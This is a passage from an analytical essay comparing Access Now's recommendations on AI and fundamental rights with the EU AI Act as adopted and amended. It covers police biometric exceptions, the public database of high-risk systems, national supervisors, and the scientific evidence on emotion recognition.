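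The Commission replied to the letter in its impact assessment of April 2021, where it cited the letter rather than Access Now's submission. It had considered but discarded bans on predictive policing, individual risk assessments in criminal law, and the use of AI in allocating social security and in border and migration control. In its view, the new requirements would make these systems sufficiently transparent, accurate and non-discriminatory, with meaningful human oversight. It also thought AI could help authorities allocate scarce resources and might reduce discrimination, since human officials can be biased too.

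This is a reasonable answer to complaints about error and bias, if the safeguards work. It does not address the objection about the presumption of innocence, because even an accurate, well-supervised prediction makes someone a suspect before any crime. The Commission was also imprecise in calling all four "prohibitions requested by NGOs", since the signatories had asked only for restrictions, rather than a ban, on welfare systems.

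The Commission's examples show how hard it was to separate welfare systems from the social scoring it did want to ban. It named SyRI, which the Dutch government had used to look for welfare fraud, and a system in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe as cases of social scoring in member states. An AI system used to look for benefit fraud could therefore be high-risk or illegal, depending on what data it uses and what happens to the people it flags.

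### The case for police exceptions

The Commission also considered a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. It rejected this because the police would lose the technology even in rare cases where it could be justified, such as an imminent terrorist threat or clear evidence that someone was about to commit a serious crime at a known place and time. It also rejected relying on the general requirements for high-risk AI to govern police use, because it thought they would not prevent arbitrary abuse. As a compromise, it allowed police use for a few purposes, with limits on the place, the duration and the people on the watchlist.

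Member state governments defended the exceptions in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. They also wanted the Act to exclude national security entirely, citing the EU treaties, which make it the sole responsibility of each member state.

The argument for using live identification in emergencies is strong in individual cases, since officers with only a photograph may not find a kidnapper in a crowded station in time. But a city can use it in an emergency only if suitable cameras and software are already in place, so even a narrow exception gives the city a reason to install a system capable of mass surveillance. It would then rely on authorisation rules to prevent wider use, a kind of safeguard that Access Now did not trust. The Commission did not support its argument with figures on how many victims or attackers live identification had helped to find.

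### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The Commission's bill of April 2021 proposed banning manipulative systems, systems that exploit vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and live biometric identification by the police in public spaces. The last ban had exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and locating suspects.

According to the chronology on europeansources.info, the Council adopted its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Parliament's position was much closer to Access Now's list than the Council's. It removed every exception for live identification and would have allowed the police to identify people in recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a court's permission. Parliament also voted to ban predictive policing based on profiling, location or past offences, and emotion recognition in policing, border management,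 workplaces and education. It did not ban all AI in migration control.

Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023. Parliament won a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. It also won a ban, which the Commission had discarded in 2021, on some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime. Lawmakers also extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. The member states kept the police exceptions and obtained the exclusion for national security.

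Under Article 5, the police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

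The use must also be strictly necessary, and a member state must pass a national law before its police can rely on any of these exceptions. Member states may adopt stricter rules or allow no exceptions. The police need permission from a court or an independent authority before each use. In an urgent case they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if permission is refused they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone.

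Under the Act, the police could no longer run the cameras in the city square every day in case a wanted person walked by. With a judge's permission, they could run them for an evening to find a murder suspect, though the software would still measure the face of everyone who passed. This counts as targeted under the Act because the police are looking for one person, but the 2021 letter's signatories considered any biometric surveillance of a public space indiscriminate by definition.

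Even without its exceptions, the ban would cover only "real-time" identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. The police could still record a square and search the footage the next day under the rules for high-risk systems. A shop that scans its customers' faces is outside the ban but has to comply with the GDPR. Border control areas do not count as publicly accessible spaces under the Act.

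The final text includes a limited form of the disclosure Access Now demanded, though the demand may not have been the cause. The police must notify national authorities of each live use, and the Commission must publish annual reports. These contain aggregated data and no sensitive operational details, so people may learn how often the police scanned crowds but not where.

When Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, Access Now called it a failure for human rights and a victory for industry and law enforcement, objecting especially to the exemptions for police and migration authorities. This criticism is fair for the rules on borders, where the Act has no specific ban, but it seems too harsh for the prohibitions as a whole, since the White Paper had proposed none.

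### Guidelines, new bans and enforcement

On 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions took effect, the Commission published guidelines on them. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that these are not binding. The guidelines narrow the practical reach of the ban on crime prediction by generally excluding software that forecasts where crimes will happen, because such software does not assess an individual. The 2021 letter had objected to forecasts of both places and people.

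In 2026 the EU used the Digital Omnibus to add two prohibitions to Article 5 that were not on Access Now's list. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers acted because "nudification" apps had spread widely since 2024.

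A provider breaks the new rules if it markets a system intended for such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Users break the rules only if they generate the material deliberately. Access Now reserved bans for uses that no safeguard could fix, but under the rule on safeguards, an image generator stays legal if its safeguards are adequate.

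Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first bans took effect. No case under Article 5 seems to have attracted wide attention by early December, although authorities may have opened investigations without announcing them.

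## Public registers, national expert centres and scientific standards

Access Now's remaining recommendations were public registers of AI systems, national centres of AI expertise and higher scientific standards. The AI Act provides for one EU database, gives regulators most of the work Access Now proposed for the centres, and bans emotion recognition at work and in education.

### The joint call for registers

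Access Now argued that every other effort to reconcile AI with fundamental rights is "doomed to fail" unless people can find out which systems are in use. Someone who loses a benefit cannot challenge a system they have never heard of, and freedom of information laws help only those who already know what to ask for.

Access Now and AlgorithmWatch called for an EU law requiring member states to set up public registers of every AI or automated decision-making system in the public sector. Those responsible for a system would have to disclose its purpose, the logic of its model and its developer, in plain language and in a standard machine-readable format. The registers could also include the results of public bodies' impact assessments. Companies would have to disclose any system that significantly affected a person, a group or society, and notify the authorities about it.

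AlgorithmWatch (2020) feared that the White Paper's sector test would miss systems with "tremendous risks", such as VioGén, which the Spanish police use to forecast gender-based violence. It also wanted binding rules to give independent researchers and journalists access to training data and results, a demand missing from Access Now's submission. Such access is important because the organisation that runs a system would write its register entry, and outsiders need data to check whether the entry is true.

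### The EU database

Article 49 of the Act requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems in Annex III before selling them or putting them into service. Public authorities must also register before they use one. The database must be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, and the European Commission's *Article 71* page has the current rules for it.

A provider's entry gives the provider's name, the system's intended purpose, and a short description of the data the system uses and its operating logic. This covers everything Access Now and AlgorithmWatch wanted an entry to contain. A public authority adds summaries of its fundamental rights impact assessment and, if it has made one, its data protection impact assessment.

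The database will cover far fewer systems than the two organisations wanted. It leaves out programs that only apply rules written by people, which the Act does not define as AI, and most public-sector AI that is not high-risk. Private companies that use a high-risk system do not have to register, though they may, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* notes. A job applicant could therefore look up a screening program but would not learn which employers use it.

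For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, Article 49(4) puts the entries in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even in that section, providers do not have to describe the operating logic, and the police do not have to summarise their impact assessments. The Act treats police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, so VioGén would belong in the closed section if it counts as AI.

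A public entry without operational details would have met most of the security concern. Police have good reason to hide details that would help suspects avoid detection, but the Spanish authorities openly discuss VioGén, and publishing its purpose and developer would hardly help a violent man. The exception also covers asylum and visa systems, whose subjects often struggle to find out how an authority reached its decision.

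Some governments have gone further on their own. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened city AI registers in 2020, and in December 2022 the Dutch government opened a national algorithm register that also includes algorithms that are not AI. It was voluntary at first, so a missing entry did not mean that an authority had no such system.

### Exempted systems and the delay

The database will also list the systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3). The Commission had planned to drop this requirement. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the plan, while civil society and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. The European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the shortened entry no longer lists the countries where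 a system is available, so a reader in Portugal will not be able to tell whether anyone offers it there.

The database is not yet running. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported for Euractiv that the Commission would open it only in the second half of 2027. The Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but not Article 49, so companies may have had to register since 2 August 2026, even though the database is not available. They are probably not in breach, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027.

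Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin may be registered even later, or never. Those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, ten years after Access Now and AlgorithmWatch asked for registers.

### The proposal for expert centres

Access Now wanted data protection authorities, equality bodies and other existing regulators to keep handling their own complaints and investigations when a case involved AI. These regulators already judge how institutions behave, and Access Now thought how a technology was used mattered more than what type it was. But the regulators were short of staff and technical expertise, so Access Now recommended that each country have an independent centre, set up by law, to help them.

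Suppose a letting agency uses software to score prospective tenants, and applicants with foreign names keep getting low scores. An equality body knows how to establish discrimination but may have nobody who can examine the software. The centre's engineers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. The equality body would then decide whether the agency had broken the law.

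Access Now also wanted the centres to advise government and industry, write guidelines for procurement, oversee public investment in AI according to public interest criteria, and report every quarter on enforcement. They would help small firms carry out human rights impact assessments and register their systems. An EU coordinator would publish an annual report. Access Now cited the Australian Human Rights Commission's 2019 discussion paper as a model. It also warned that the EU had lost the expertise of the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, one of the best-resourced data protection authorities, through Brexit.

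Some of these jobs conflict. A centre that helped a company write its impact assessment would struggle to examine the same system impartially for a regulator later. Without regulatory powers, the centre also could not make the letting agency hand over its software or records, so it would depend on the equality body's powers, which vary between countries.

Other respondents to the White Paper wanted a stronger institution. Of the 408 position papers that Renda and colleagues analysed, at least 39 called for a new EU-level body and 14 opposed a new institution. An EU body could pool scarce specialists and deal with companies that operate in every member state. But it would know less about local housing or welfare law, and Access Now's point about use applies mostly to cases in areas like these.

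### The supervisors under the Act

Under the Act, each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which can demand technical documentation and training data and order a system off the market. Governments may set up a new body, as Spain did with its specialist agency, or choose an existing one, as Germany did with the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecoms and energy. For AI in policing, migration and the courts, the supervisor must be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. This is close to Access Now's preference for existing regulators.

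At EU level, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Omnibus also made it solely responsible for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions cover products with their own safety laws, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions. A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit can ask it to investigate, and the Office has four months to reply. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it lacks the independence that Access Now wanted for its centres.

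Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, now share enforcement. Some countries set up their authorities late.

Article 77 comes closest to the help Access Now wanted. An equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents the body has obtained are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were violated. The authority must closely involve the equality body in the test, and since the Omnibus the two have had to assist each other.

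In the letting agency case, one advantage of this procedure over Access Now's centre would be that the market surveillance authority can compel the provider to cooperate. But Annex III doesn't list tenant scoring, so the equality body probably couldn't demand a test under the Act and would have to rely on discrimination law and its own budget. Access Now's centre could have helped with systems of any risk class.

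The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Member states can call on these experts for enforcement, but may have to pay for their time. The other task Access Now gave the centres, supporting small firms, has largely gone to the regulators, who may advise these firms. By August 2027, every country must also have access to at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test new systems under supervision.

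### The argument about false science

Access Now based its last recommendation on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group, which required trustworthy AI to be robust, meaning safe, secure and reliable. It argued that no system can be any of these if it rests on "flawed scientific premises". Its main example was software that supposedly recognises emotions from faces. It also mentioned attempts to infer sexual orientation, criminality or terrorism from faces or personal data.

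To build emotion recognition software, developers collect photographs, ask people to label each face "angry", "happy" and so on, and train a program to reproduce the labels. They then test it on other labelled photographs. A score of 95% means that the program agrees with the labellers 95% of the time. If the labellers wrongly assumed that scowling people are angry, the program will make the same mistake, and adding more photographs labelled the same way will not correct it.

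A system can be useful without a correct theory behind it, since a program could predict something accurately for reasons nobody understands. But its developer would have to check the predictions against what they are meant to predict, and what a person feels is hard to establish independently. Access Now would have had a firmer rule if it had asked for evidence from such checks instead of referring generally to high scientific standards.

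### The evidence on emotion and faces

Access Now relied on *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers. The Association for Psychological Science commissioned it from scientists who initially disagreed on the subject. They examined more than 1,000 papers, focusing on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people reliably make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations.

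Barrett and her colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average only about 30% of the time. Software that used scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most of it. It would also label some people as angry when they were not, because people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. The reviewers concluded that the science of emotion was "ill-equipped to support" companies' efforts to read emotions from faces.

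Other psychologists thought this was too negative. In the same issue of the journal, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that research had focused too much on six emotions and a few posed faces. They said people express many more emotions, through the voice and body as well as the face. Cowen and other colleagues then used software to analyse about six million online videos from 144 countries. They reported in *Nature* in 2021 that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world.

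That study is evidence of regularities across cultures, but it did not measure what the people in the videos felt. A tendency across millions of videos is also weak evidence of whether one job applicant is nervous or bored. Access Now overstated its case when it wrote that there was "no scientific evidence" for automated emotion detection of this type, but the evidence supports its objection to using such software for decisions about individuals.

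### SEWA and iBorderCtrl

Access Now complained that the EU was funding this kind of work through Horizon 2020. One project, SEWA, aimed to build a system that recommends adverts based on people's reactions. Its researchers recorded 398 volunteers from six cultures as they watched adverts and discussed them by video. They analysed voices as well as faces, and rated how positive and how strong the reactions were, so Barrett's criticism of the six standard emotions applies to SEWA less directly than Access Now implied. A bad recommendation would also do little harm.

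iBorderCtrl was a more serious case. The EU spent €4.5 million on this project, which developed an automated interview for travellers. A traveller answered 13 questions in front of a webcam while software looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly revealed lies. Access Now replied that lie detection has never had substantial scientific support and that the analysis of these movements was just as questionable.

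The results available at the time gave little reason to trust the system. The developers reported an accuracy of about 75% in an early test with 32 people. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag about 250 of every 1,000 honest travellers. When a reporter for The Intercept tried it at the Serbian-Hungarian border in 2019 and answered truthfully, it classified four of her answers as false.

The Commission defended iBorderCtrl as research that used volunteers and made no real decisions about who could enter the EU. This is a fair point, since research can show that an idea does not work. But being research also made independent scrutiny of the project more important, and outsiders had trouble getting the documents.

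Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, requested the documents in 2018. The EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, withheld much of the material, including an ethics report, to protect the companies' commercial interests. Breyer sued, and in December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled partly in his favour. It held that the agency had failed to deal with his request for documents about the project's authorisation, and that it could not withhold the parts of other documents that were not commercially sensitive.

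The agency could still protect the companies' methods. The General Court accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether such technology was desirable and deserved public money, but thought publishing the project's results would satisfy that interest. Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. The ruling lets people debate a project's results, but usually only after the EU has spent the money. Access Now's proposed registers would not have solved this problem, because they were for systems in use.

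### The ban on emotion recognition

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, include much of the scientific criticism of emotion recognition. One states that the technology has limited reliability, lacks specificity and generalises poorly, as Barrett and her colleagues had found. But Article 5 bans it only in workplaces and educational institutions, where people may be unable to refuse.

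The Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment as well. A call centre may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff, but may use it on customers. The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety purposes narrowly, so an employer cannot rely on it to monitor general stress levels. Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions, so the ban does not cover software that warns a driver who is falling asleep. The ban also does not cover software that infers emotions only from written text, because it applies only to biometric data, such as faces, voices and the way people type.

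Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal. The high-risk rules will apply to it from December 2027, and since August 2026 most organisations that use it have had to tell the people exposed to it. A shop could therefore show customers advertisements based on their expressions, as SEWA intended, if it informed them and complied with data protection law.

The limits of the ban are hard to justify on scientific grounds, though they make sense as protection against employers and schools. Software that cannot tell whether an employee is angry will not work better on a suspect in a police station, who is even less able to refuse. Border authorities could also use a system like iBorderCtrl, because the Act classifies lie detectors for migration control as high-risk rather than banning them. Its entry would be in the closed section of the EU database.

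The Act has no general requirement for providers to prove that the science behind a system is sound. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state how they measured it. They must also examine their assumptions about what their training data represent. A strict regulator could use this duty to ask why a provider treats a scowl as a sign of anger or a twitch as a sign of lying. The duty would not apply to systems developed solely for scientific research, because the Act does not cover them.
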